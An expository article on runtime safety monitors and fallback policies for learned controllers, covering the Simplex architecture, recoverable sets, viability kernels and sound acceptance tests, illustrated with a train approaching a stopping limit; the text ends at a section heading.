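# Runtime Safety Monitors and Fallback Policies in Sequential Decision Making

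## An untrusted policy, a monitor and a fallback

A runtime safety monitor checks each action that another component proposes while a system is running, and blocks any action after which the system could no longer be kept safe. When it blocks one, a simpler policy that engineers trust acts instead. This arrangement comes from control engineering, where it protects aircraft, road vehicles, spacecraft and robots. Reinforcement learning researchers have since adopted it for policies learned by trial and error. It is attractive because the safety of the whole system need not depend on the component that chooses most of the actions.

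### Deciding step by step

In a sequential decision problem a person or a machine acts again and again, and each action changes the situation in which the next one falls due. The situation at a given moment is the *state*; for a vehicle this might be its position and speed. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The *dynamics* are the law by which the present state and action produce the next state, and a *disturbance* is any influence on that next state which the policy does not choose, such as a gust of wind. In symbols:

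s′ = f(s, a, w)

Here s is the state, a the action, w the disturbance, f the dynamics and s′ the state one step later. Control engineers write x for the state and u for the action, and call the policy a controller. But Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the two fields share the underlying concepts.

Such problems are hard because an action can look harmless, or even beneficial, and do its damage several steps later by leaving no good action to take. The damage may also be permanent. A robot's failed attempt can break an object or leave the robot somewhere from which it cannot continue its original plan. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the field's basic difficulties.

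*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error. The policy, now usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters, tries actions and receives a numerical *reward* for what follows. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward over time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the method as a general framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty and with delayed consequences. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained policy follows, and a high average reward does not rule out a rare disaster.

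### Why proof and testing fall short

Verifying a policy means showing that it meets its requirement in every situation it can encounter. Engineers can often do this for a simple controller with a handful of variables. Hobbs and colleagues mention notable efforts to build neural controllers that can be proved safe, but they judge that the complexity and dynamic nature of these systems often rule out a rigorous guarantee. Retraining also changes the network, so a proof about the old version does not carry over to the new one.

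The alternative is to run the policy for a long time and count its failures. Commercial aviation gives an idea of how long. Its designers must deal with every failure likelier than "extremely improbable", which Hobbs and colleagues give as a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours. If failures strike at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of getting through t hours without one is

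R(t) = e^(−λt),

the exponential reliability function, the most commonly used one according to the course slides of the University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A policy that fails on average once in 10,000 hours therefore has a 90 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that λ is no greater than 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a run without failures of at least ln 20 / λ hours. That is about three billion hours, or some 340,000 years of flight for a single aircraft. A thousand aircraft that never landed would still need 340 years, and any change to the policy sets the count back to zero. Simulators run faster than the world does, but then the result is only as good as the simulator, and the rare event may be one its programmers did not think of.

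An unverified policy can still be useful. In *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) had a drone repeatedly visit four points using the low-level controller of a standard autopilot. At high speed the drone overshot, and some of its paths ran into obstacles. A second controller, built from data, usually followed a figure of eight closely but occasionally strayed dangerously far from it. Both controllers were usable for most of a mission, so discarding them would sacrifice a good deal of performance, but relying on either one alone would eventually wreck the drone.

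### One decision cycle

The solution is to divide the work among three parts. The *untrusted policy* proposes actions and is designed for performance. The *fallback policy*, written β, is designed only for safety and may be slow, crude or wasteful. The *runtime monitor* selects which policy's action is executed.

A cycle begins when sensors deliver an estimate of the state s. The untrusted policy looks at s and proposes an action a, which so far is only a request. The monitor then evaluates its *acceptance test*, a formula that comes out true or false for the pair (s, a). If the test comes out true, the system executes a unchanged. If it comes out false, the system discards a and executes β(s), the fallback's choice for the same state. The world moves on to s′, the sensors report again, and the next cycle starts. Put as a rule:

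executed action = a if (s, a) passes the test, and β(s) if it does not.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the same thing as a mapping from a state and a *desired* input to an *actual* input. The first aim is to keep the system safe, and the second is to stay as close to the desired input as safety allows. Some monitors therefore don't switch to the fallback but change the proposal by the smallest amount that makes it acceptable, so that a car brakes a little instead of fully. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reserves the name *safety filter* for monitors that correct the proposal and *runtime assurance* for those that switch, though many authors use the two terms more loosely. Both kinds of monitor must be able to intervene, because an alarm alone does not stop a dangerous action.

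The test can examine an untrusted program's output instead of the program itself. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a programmer who has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The programmer can safely use the fast one with the help of a small verified component, which lets it rearrange the items of a list but not add, delete or alter any, then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list. The combination sorts correctly whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that a human could take the fast program's place.

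Sorting is an easy case for a monitor because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A steering command such as "three degrees left" cannot be checked for correctness in the same way, since its merit depends on everything that happens afterwards. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to instead, and to allow the command if that state is still within the region the simple controller can handle.

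### The Simplex architecture and its descendants

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed this idea in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*, out of concern about factory software. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality with a minor change to the control program. But the technician who wrote the program had left, the last attempt to modify it had brought down the whole process, and the line manager did not want another attempt.

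The usual protection against faults at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take a majority vote. However, copies share their design errors, and voting leads to what the report calls the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect because the old majority outvotes them, while upgrading the majority lets a bug in the new version bring down the system. Sha and colleagues therefore dropped the requirement that redundant programs agree. Two programs may produce different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep a passenger alive. A new controller could then run the plant with an old, dependable one as a backup.

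They demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. According to the report, their changes could improve the control of the pendulum but never degrade it. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the architecture to a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing. In a companion article of the same year, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, they derived the switching logic that picks the controller in each sampling period, from the path of the physical system through its states.

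The standard form of Simplex has an *advanced controller*, a *baseline controller* and a *decision module*. According to Phan, Yang and colleagues in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, engineers must certify in advance that the baseline controller keeps the plant inside a prescribed safety region. They must also certify the decision module, which hands control to the baseline controller when the plant is in danger of leaving that region within the next update period.

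The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design. Its normal flight control software was new and elaborate. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, which Sha says had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise.

Researchers in other fields arrived at the same design, often independently. Hobbs and colleagues list active safety, emergency braking, sandboxing and conflict resolution among its names. In reinforcement learning it is called a *shield*, and one well-known form is computed before the system runs by solving a game against the environment. Within the Simplex line of work, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the baseline controller's behaviour at runtime, so it does not have to be verified in advance. The main terms correspond roughly as follows.

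| Part | Simplex papers | Control engineering | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted policy | advanced or complex controller | primary or nominal controller | learned policy, agent |
| Monitor | decision module | safety filter, runtime assurance mechanism | shield |
| Fallback policy | baseline or safety controller | backup or recovery controller | backup policy |

### What needs trust and what does not

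The safety argument does not require the untrusted policy to be verified. The policy may be a neural network, a program full of bugs or a person. Sha's example of a component that nobody could verify is a hospital patient with a button that releases morphine. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. In another case, the untrusted component was a student pilot who lost consciousness in an F-16 in May 2016, during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A monitor called Auto GCAS (Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System) then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recount the incident and use Auto GCAS as their main example.

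Because the argument does not depend on how the untrusted policy generates its proposals, engineers can replace that policy without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this *separation* and considers it the design's main appeal for learned components, which change too often for anyone to certify the full system each time. The same paper warns that one widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the separation. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a monitor should raise confidence in a system whose main controller already deserves some, and that designers should use a simple controller without a monitor where it would do the whole job.

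The monitor and the fallback must be trusted, and so must the way they share a system with the untrusted software. Sha says someone must verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted part, and that the trusted part gets its turn on the processor in time. Otherwise, a buggy controller stuck in an endless loop could deprive the fallback of computing time just when the system needed it. The 1995 design addressed this danger by giving the safety software higher priority. It also routed the untrusted program's outside communications through the safety software.

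The monitor depends on two more things outside the software that decides. It knows the state only through sensors, and Desai and colleagues explicitly assume that their state estimators are accurate within bounds. It also predicts an action's effects from a model of the dynamics. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change the dynamics, and that a Simplex design made for the intact machine may then no longer work.

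### A train approaching a limit

A train example can show how all of these parts work. The train runs along a straight track towards a limit that it must not pass. Its state is its distance d to the limit in metres and its speed v in metres per second. It has two possible actions, accelerating at 1 m/s² and braking at 2 m/s². One is chosen each second and lasts the full second unless braking stops the train sooner. Once stopped, the train stays still while the brakes are on.

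The untrusted policy is a learned driver with a reward for arriving early. It may brake at the right time, or it may have learned a habit that works elsewhere but fails on this stretch of track. The fallback brakes every second until the train stops. At first we assume there are no disturbances: the rails are dry, the brakes deliver exactly 2 m/s², and the sensors measure d and v without error.

A monitor that called for the brakes only when the train reached the limit would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but certainly will. A fixed margin in metres is not enough either, because a distance that is ample for a slow train may be too short for a fast one. Checking that the brakes would suffice now also falls short, because the monitor can next intervene only a second later, when the train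 will be nearer the limit and, if it has accelerated, faster. But a monitor that rejected every proposal would keep the train safe only by preventing it from arriving. What must the monitor check before it allows another second of acceleration, so that the fallback never takes over too late?

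## Safe, recoverable and irrecoverable states

A monitor can trigger the fallback in time only if it can identify which states the fallback can still handle. Engineers and mathematicians therefore distinguish several sets of states, some defined only by the present moment and others by everything that could happen afterward.

### Defining the sets

The *safe set* S contains every state that does not itself violate the safety requirement. The train must not pass the limit, so

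S = {(d, v) : d ≥ 0}.

Membership in S does not depend on speed, so a train one metre before the limit belongs to S even at 30 m/s. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the literature uses "safe states" inconsistently. It applies the term to every state outside failure, so a robot that has stumbled and can no longer recover still counts as safe until it hits the ground. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, calls such a collection of states the constraint set, and reserves "safe set" for a set in which some control can keep the robot indefinitely.

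An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves while a given policy acts. If W stands for the disturbances that can occur, a set I is invariant under a policy π when

f(s, π(s), w) ∈ I for every s in I and every w in W.

An invariant set is not necessarily safe. A train standing ten metres past the limit with its brakes on will stay there, so such states form an invariant set. The safe set is not invariant under braking, because it includes states in which the train is moving too fast and is too close to the limit to stop in time.

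A *terminal set* T lies inside S and is invariant under the fallback β. For the train, T contains every state with v = 0 and d ≥ 0. These states would not form a terminal set if the fallback released the brakes on a downhill slope, because the train would start to roll. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, builds terminal sets from states in which a robot can safely rest, such as standing upright for a walking robot.

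The *recoverable set* R(β) contains the states from which the fallback keeps the system safe from then on:

R(β) = {s₀ : s_t ∈ S for all t ≥ 0, whatever the disturbances}, where s_(t+1) = f(s_t, β(s_t), w_t).

Checking the train's position once a second is enough to detect any crossing of the limit, because the train cannot reverse and will still be past the limit at the next check.

The *viability kernel* K is the largest set from which some policy can do the same:

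K = {s₀ : there is a policy π under which s_t ∈ S for all t ≥ 0, whatever the disturbances}.

States outside K are irrecoverable. The definitions of K and R(β) differ only in that β is fixed in advance, while π may be any policy. Aubin (2011) makes a similar distinction in *Viability and Capturability*. If someone can choose the controls, only one possible trajectory has to stay within the permitted region, but if chance or an opponent decides, every trajectory must. Once the fallback takes over, there are no controls left to choose and only disturbances remain, so R(β) is an example of what Aubin calls an invariance kernel.

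### How the sets nest

For any fallback and any terminal set that belongs to it,

T ⊆ R(β) ⊆ K ⊆ S.

From any state in T, the fallback keeps the system in T, which is safe, so T lies inside R(β). The fallback is one of the available policies, so R(β) lies inside K. A system that stays safe from now on must be safe now, so K lies inside S.

The train shows that each of these sets can be strictly smaller than the next. Braking at a rate b from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres. At 2 m/s² this comes to v²/4, which is 25 metres at 10 m/s and 100 metres at 20 m/s. The recoverable set of the full brakes is therefore

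R(β) = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/4}.

No other policy can save the train from more states, because every second without braking leaves it closer and faster than braking would. With this fallback, R(β) therefore equals K.

A train 20 metres before the limit and moving at 10 m/s has not violated anything yet, but it needs 25 metres to stop. Even if it brakes at once, it passes the limit after about 2.8 seconds at √(10² − 2 · 2 · 20) = √20, or about 4.5 m/s. Any other choice makes it pass faster, so the state is in S but not in K.

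Suppose the operator gives the train a gentler fallback that brakes at only 1 m/s², to protect standing passengers. This fallback needs v²/2 metres to stop the train, or 50 metres at 10 m/s. The kernel is unchanged because the train still has its full brakes, but the recoverable set is smaller. At 10 m/s, with between 25 and 50 metres left, full braking can still stop the train in time, but this fallback cannot.

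| Distance and speed | Full braking, 2 m/s² | Gentle braking, 1 m/s² | Smallest set containing the state, if the fallback is gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m, standing | stays put | stays put | T |
| 60 m, 10 m/s | stops 35 m before the limit | stops 10 m before the limit | R(β) |
| 30 m, 10 m/s | stops 5 m before the limit | passes it at 6.3 m/s | K |
| 20 m, 10 m/s | passes it at 4.5 m/s | passes it at 7.7 m/s | S |

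A monitor has to use R(β), even though K is larger, because a policy that would save the train at 30 metres is no help if a different policy takes over. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives an example in which the right policy exists but nobody knows which one it is. A robot can move to a place from which there is certainly a way back, but the way back runs through one of two neighbouring states, each with probability one half, and the robot does not know which. Moldovan and Abbeel count the move as unsafe.

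Definitions in the Simplex tradition explicitly mention the fallback controller. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* (Yang, Islam and colleagues) calls a state recoverable if the baseline controller can take over there and keep the plant safe from then on. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) keeps the word "viable" but ties it to a single manoeuvre. A robot arm's state is viable if the arm, decelerating as hard as it can against its present motion, stops without hitting itself. States from which the arm could avoid a collision only by swerving are therefore not viable, so a monitor using this simpler definition will sometimes step in when the arm could still have avoided a collision.

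### Viability theory and inevitable collisions

The kernel comes from *viability theory*, which Jean-Pierre Aubin developed with economies and other social systems in mind. In *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982), he argued that nobody can predict such systems well enough to plan an optimal course. His theory instead selects the courses that respect given constraints at every instant, such as courses of consumption that never exceed the available goods. While the state is inside the permitted region, the system can keep its current control. At the boundary it has to find a control that pushes the state back inwards. If there is none, and the region cannot be enlarged, the course ends. Aubin's later book credits Henri Poincaré with an older name, the *shadow*, for the kernel's complement, which is the set of permitted states from which every course leaves the region in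 finite time.

*Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines these as states from which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The definition takes into account how both the robot and the obstacles move. The paper applies it to planning in partly unknown surroundings, where the robot must avoid any state in which an unexpected obstacle would make a collision inevitable. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) calculates the region these states occupy for a point mass that can accelerate or brake at no more than 1 m/s². At a speed of v m/s, the mass needs v²/2 metres to stop, so the region in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed.

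In a system without disturbances, failure is certain from any safe state outside the kernel, and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) adds that it comes within a finite time. With disturbances, a state can be irrecoverable even when failure is not certain, because *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the policy to keep the system safe against every disturbance. Suppose wet leaves could cut the train's full brakes to 1 m/s². A train 40 metres from the limit at 10 m/s will stop in time if the rails are clean, but the state is still irrecoverable because no policy can guarantee that it stops in time.

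### Recoverable does not mean reversible

People often think of a safe action as one they can undo, and Moldovan and Abbeel formalized this idea for robots that explore unfamiliar environments. Most exploration methods of the time assumed that an environment is *ergodic*, meaning that every state can be reached from every other by some policy. Physical systems rarely meet this assumption. A crashed helicopter, for example, cannot fly back to its starting point. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore call an exploration policy δ-safe if there is a return policy that brings the robot home with probability at least δ whenever someone recalls it, for instance because fuel is running low.

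*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes these as policies that let the agent "recover from any visited state". Recovering in that sense means returning, whereas a state in R(β) need only allow a safe future. The train has no reverse gear, so a rule that allowed only reversible actions would keep it at the station forever, yet it can stop safely from most of the states it passes through. LaValle gives a similar example of a car that cannot back out of a dead-end alley. The car is trapped, but it can stay there without hitting anything, so it is not in the region of inevitable collision. Moldovan and Abbeel's skier avoids a valley with no lift back up, but a skier in that valley may be stuck and still unharmed.

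A system can also be able to return to its starting point without being safe, which is more dangerous. If the train had a reverse gear, it could run past the limit and then back up to where it began, but it would still have violated the limit. The 2016 paper guards against this by requiring both the ability to return and a safety constraint on every step. The two ideas coincide when home is a terminal set, as it is for the learner's helicopter, which stays safe once it is back on the ground.

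Moldovan and Abbeel also object to defining safety by sets of states. They construct a small environment in which two policies share a state and an action, yet one policy meets a safety level of 80 per cent and the other is certain to end in a state with no way out. The policies differ in how often they visit the risky part, so Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies, not states. This is right as long as some risk is permitted, because each visit then uses up part of the permitted risk. The objection does not affect R(β) as defined above, because R(β) is already defined for the policy that will act and permits no risk. It applies again when a designer replaces "whatever the disturbances" with a stated probability.

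### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

Safety over the next few steps does not guarantee recoverability. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) points out that a system can be in a state where some action avoids immediate failure but every continuation fails later. The train 20 metres from the limit at 10 m/s is in such a state. After one second of full braking it is 11 metres from the limit at 8 m/s, and after two seconds it is 4 metres away at 6 m/s. It passes the limit during the third second, so a test that covered only the first two seconds would miss the failure.

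A longer horizon only moves the error to higher speeds. Suppose the test looks ten seconds ahead, and the train is 205 metres from the limit at 30 m/s. It needs 225 metres to stop. After ten seconds of full braking, it is still 5 metres short of the limit but moving at 10 m/s, and it passes the limit about half a second later. For any horizon of N seconds, a train that starts faster than 2N m/s will still be moving after N seconds of full braking, and from some starting distances it will then be just short of the limit.

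Yang and colleagues define recoverable states over an unbounded horizon because in general nobody can say in advance how long the baseline controller needs to overcome the plant's momentum. As Aubin remarks, however, a simulation covers only finitely many steps, and good behaviour over those steps does not show that it will continue.

The terminal set resolves the difficulty. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define a recoverable set with a finite horizon that has to end there. In discrete steps it is

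R(β, N) = {s₀ : s_t ∈ S for t = 0, …, N, and s_N ∈ T, whatever the disturbances},

with the fallback acting throughout. The calculation covers the first N steps. From then on the system is in T, the fallback keeps it there, and every state in T is safe. A finite calculation has thus established safety for all time, and

T ⊆ R(β, N) ⊆ R(β).

The argument fails if T is not invariant under β, which is why Kim and colleagues make this a condition of their theorem.

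With a terminal set, a horizon that is too short makes the monitor interfere unnecessarily, but it does not let the train run past the limit. Without a terminal set, the monitor can miss an accident that happens after the horizon ends. For example, a train one kilometre from the limit at 30 m/s is in no danger, but it takes 15 seconds to stop, so a ten-second test with a terminal set does not accept the state as recoverable. If the train's top speed is 40 m/s, a horizon of 20 seconds covers every state from which the brakes can stop the train before the limit. A horizon of zero leaves only T itself, and Bastani notes that a robot whose only recoverable states are its resting states never moves.

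### A system that cannot stop

The train has a convenient terminal set because it can stop and stay stopped, which an aircraft in flight cannot do. LaValle imagines a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. Once inside, it may have no way to avoid a collision. In that case, every state in the cave is irrecoverable, and so is every state outside from which the aeroplane can no longer avoid flying in.

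In open air the aircraft can circle at a safe height. If the state consists only of position and velocity, the circling states form an invariant set and could serve as T. But the aircraft burns fuel, and the amount left limits what it can do next, so fuel has to be part of the state. The aircraft has less fuel after each circle, so it must eventually leave any set of flying states. If the safe set contained only flying states, its viability kernel would be empty. Aubin calls a region with an empty kernel a *repeller*.

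The remedy is to count an aircraft parked on a runway as safe and to use the parked states as T. The fallback flies to the nearest runway and lands. A flying state is then recoverable if the route is safe and the fuel lasts until landing. If the aircraft has fuel for 40 minutes and the only runway is 30 minutes away, it can circle for ten minutes and still land. After eleven minutes it has fuel for only 29, so its state is irrecoverable, even though it can keep flying for that long with nothing visibly wrong. A test that checked only the next 20 minutes of flight and did not require a landing would accept this state.

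Aubin's general definition of the kernel allows for such systems by adding a *target*. The system must stay within the permitted region either forever or until it reaches the target in finite time. The states from which it can do the latter form the target's *capture basin*. An aircraft with limited fuel cannot fly forever, so its kernel is the capture basin of the runways. A recoverable aircraft need not be able to return to where it took off. Far out over an ocean, it may lack the fuel to turn back but still have enough to land on the other side.

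Bastani lists a hovering quadcopter among the robots that can rest safely, which is correct in a model with no battery. When the state includes the battery's charge, hovering, like circling, is not a terminal set, and the fallback has to land the quadcopter before the charge runs out.

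## The logical form of the monitor's test

A recoverable set contains only states, but the monitor has to evaluate a state together with a proposed action. There are several plausible ways to turn the set into a test, and most of them let the train run past the limit.

### Tests that accept too much

One candidate test accepts every proposal as long as the present state is recoverable. This test ignores the proposed action. At 10 m/s with exactly 25 metres left, the train can stop before the limit only if it brakes fully at once. The state is still recoverable, so the test lets the learned driver do anything. If the driver accelerates, the train covers 10.5 metres in the next second and is then 14.5 metres from the limit at 11 m/s, but it needs 30.25 metres to stop. The monitor now triggers full braking, but the train passes the limit at √(11² − 4 · 14.5) = √63, or about 7.9 m/s.

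Another candidate test checks whether the next state is safe. After the one second of acceleration, the train is still 14.5 metres short of the limit, so this test accepts the same proposal, with the same result. Combining the two tests does not help, because the proposal passes both.

In a more elaborate candidate test, the monitor simulates the system under the untrusted controller up to some horizon and switches to the fallback only if the simulation reaches an unsafe state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes this design as natural and popular. With a horizon of two seconds, a driver who keeps accelerating from 25 metres before the limit ends up 3 metres before it at 12 m/s. The monitor accepts because nothing unsafe happens within the horizon, although a train at 12 m/s needs 36 metres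 to stop.

The sound test checks whether the *next* state is *recoverable*. One second of acceleration takes the train v + ½ metres closer to the limit and raises its speed to v + 1, so the monitor may accept it only if

d − (v + ½) ≥ (v + 1)²/4.

At 10 m/s with 40 metres left, accelerating would leave 29.5 metres, less than the 30.25 the train needs to stop, so the monitor rejects it. With 41 metres left, accelerating would leave 30.5, so the monitor accepts it. The threshold is 40.75 metres. The table gives the corresponding threshold for each candidate and shows what happens if the driver accelerates there and the monitor brakes a second later.

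| Condition for accepting | Accepts acceleration at 10 m/s from | Outcome at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Present state is recoverable | 25 m | passes the limit at 7.9 m/s |
| Next state is safe | 10.5 m | passes the limit at 11 m/s |
| Two simulated seconds of acceleration are safe | 22 m | passes the limit at 8.7 m/s |
| Next state is recoverable | 40.75 m | stops at the limit |

The sound test never rejects full braking in a recoverable state. If a train has 25 metres left and is moving at 10 m/s, one second of full braking leaves it with 16 metres at 8 m/s, which is exactly the distance it then needs to stop. A monitor that starts in a recoverable state therefore always has at least one acceptable action, and the safety proof relies on this.

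### Lookahead in a three-state automaton

Miller and colleagues reproduce the train's problem without any physics, in an automaton with three states: a starting state q₀, a state q₁ and an unsafe state. In q₀ the safety controller stays put, while the untrusted controller moves to q₁. From q₁ both controllers lead to the unsafe state.

Some monitors use the untrusted controller exactly when its next state lies in a chosen set. If that set contains all the safe states, the monitor allows the move to q₁, because q₁ is itself safe. The system then fails one step later, whichever controller acts. Looking further ahead doesn't prevent this, since there can always be more states between q₁ and the failure. If the chosen set is recoverable instead, it can contain only q₀. The monitor then rejects the move, and the system stays in q₀ permanently.

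In a second automaton, the only change is that the untrusted controller returns from q₁ to q₀. The safety controller still fails from q₁, so q₀ is still the only recoverable state and the monitor still rejects every proposal. But the untrusted controller would have been safe, alternating between q₀ and q₁ forever. Suppose each use of the untrusted controller earns one point, discounted by a factor of γ per step. The sound test keeps the system safe but is not optimal, because the monitored system earns nothing, whereas always using the untrusted controller earns 1/(1 − γ) points, or 10 for γ = 0.9.

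This loss follows from assuming nothing about the untrusted policy. A monitor could allow the move to q₁ only if the untrusted controller were guaranteed to return, and retraining might remove that guarantee. The same loss occurs with the train whose gentle fallback brakes at 1 m/s². At 10 m/s with 60 metres left, a second of acceleration would leave 49.5 metres, but the gentle brakes would need 60.5 to stop the train. The monitor must block the acceleration, even if the learned driver would have braked fully in time.

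Miller and colleagues accept a switching rule that depends on a particular controller in return for better performance. They train the rule by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for unsafe states. In simulated driving and flying, their rule often used the untrusted controller over 50 per cent more than lookahead did. For most of the scenarios, they found the recoverable set too hard to compute, so they gave the lookahead monitors the safe set instead. Some of those monitors violated safety.

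### The quantifiers and their order

So far the next state has been certain. With disturbances, one action can lead to many next states, and all of them have to be recoverable:

accept(s, a) ⇔ for every w in W: f(s, a, w) ∈ R(β).

Writing out the definition of R(β) gives the test in full:

accept(s, a) ⇔ for all w₀, w₁, w₂, … in W and all t ≥ 1: s_t ∈ S,

where s₁ = f(s, a, w₀) and s_(t+1) = f(s_t, β(s_t), w_t).

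The proposed action a appears only in the first step of the formula. Every later step uses the fallback policy β, so the monitor does not have to predict what the untrusted policy would do next. It also does not have to search for a safe sequence of actions, because β is given.

The test must require every possible next state to be recoverable. If wet leaves may reduce braking to 1 m/s², a train that accelerates from 10 to 11 m/s may then need 60.5 metres to stop instead of 30.25, so the threshold for acceleration rises from 40.75 to 71 metres. A test that required only *some* possible next state to be recoverable would still allow acceleration at 41 metres, and the train would pass the limit whenever there were leaves on the rails.

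A subtler error concerns the order of the quantifiers. The designer has to find a fallback that works whatever happens:

there is a β such that, for all w₀, w₁, w₂, …, the system stays safe.

Swapping the two parts gives a weaker statement:

for all w₀, w₁, w₂, … there are actions a₁, a₂, … such that the system stays safe.

In the weaker statement, the actions may depend on the whole sequence of disturbances, as if someone knew it beforehand. Suppose a train is going too fast to stop before a junction, and one of the two tracks ahead is blocked. Whichever track is blocked, taking the other is safe, so the weaker statement is true. But a driver who cannot tell which track is blocked has no safe choice, and a monitor based on the weaker statement would still let the train get into this situation.

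A fallback can still respond to what has already happened, because β is a rule that depends on the state, not a fixed list of actions. If a signal before the junction shows which track is blocked, the signal is part of the state, and the rule "take the clear track" is a valid fallback. On the original straight line, the order makes no difference because full braking is the best response to every disturbance. An engineer who tried a faulty test only on such a system would not notice the fault.

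Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems*, explain the order of the quantifiers in terms of information. The input quantified second may depend on the one quantified first, so a cautious estimate in discrete time puts the disturbance second. In continuous time the controller sees the effect of a disturbance immediately and can respond arbitrarily fast, so this simple ordering no longer describes the information available to each side. Kaynama and colleagues write "for all disturbances, there is a control", the order that would be unsound in discrete time. Here the disturbances are strategies that can depend on the control so far but not on its future values, and the disturbance keeps a slight advantage even in this order. Whether an order is sound therefore depends on what the variables range over.

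According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the safety theorem holds for any fallback policy, provided the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. A weak fallback only makes the monitor intervene more often.

### Box and diamond

The formula above contains infinitely many quantifiers, and a real train moves continuously between decisions. *Differential dynamic logic*, a logic for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, provides a finite notation for such statements and rules for proving them. Its formulas contain small programs, which may leave some choices unspecified.

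| Notation | Meaning | On the train |
|---|---|---|
| a := −2 | set a variable to a value | apply the brakes |
| f := * | set a variable to any value at all | (for a controller with many possible settings) |
| ?Q | continue only if Q is true | accelerate only if there is room |
| α ∪ β | run either program | brake or accelerate |
| α; β | run α, then β | decide, then move |
| {x′ = … & Q} | follow a differential equation for some time while Q holds | move for at most one second |
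| α* | repeat any number of times | keep driving |

For a program α, the *box* formula [α]P means that P is true after all runs of α, and the *diamond* formula ⟨α⟩P means that P is true after at least one run. A safety claim uses the box because a single bad run is enough to cause an accident. However, if α has no runs because every choice fails some test, then [α]P is true whatever P is. The formula ⟨α⟩true rules this out because it means that α has at least one run.

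Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a train as their first example. With the numbers used here, and with d for the remaining distance, their controller and their model of the motion become

Ctrl ≡ (a := −2) ∪ (?(d ≥ v + ½ + (v + 1)²/4); a := 1)

Plant ≡ t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1 ∧ v ≥ 0}.

Braking is always allowed, while acceleration has a condition in front of it, its *guard*. The clock t makes sure that the controller gets another turn within a second, and v ≥ 0 keeps the train from rolling backwards. The safety claim is

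Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

Init is the condition d ≥ v²/4, and Safe is d ≥ 0. The claim is that a train that starts in a recoverable state never passes the limit, however many times the driver acts and the train moves, and whichever permitted action the driver chooses each time. Ctrl describes every driver that respects the guard, so one proof covers them all, including a neural network under a monitor.

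The guard comes from the acceptance test. In *CESAR* (2023), Kabra, Laurent and colleagues present a method that fills in missing guards automatically, and they allow an action when one run of it preserves the invariant. For acceleration this condition is

[a := 1; Plant] d ≥ v²/4.

The box covers all runs, and the train may move for any time t up to one second before the next decision. Solving the equations of motion gives

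d − vt − t²/2 ≥ (v + t)²/4 for every t from 0 to 1.

Moving the terms in v and t to the right leaves d ≥ vt + t²/2 + (v + t)²/4. The right-hand side grows with t, so the worst case is t = 1, and the condition reduces to d ≥ v + ½ + (v + 1)²/4. This is the inequality found earlier, which gives a threshold of 40.75 metres at 10 m/s. The monitor can evaluate it by arithmetic on the measured values of d and v, without a simulation or a quantifier.

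### ModelPlex and its water tank

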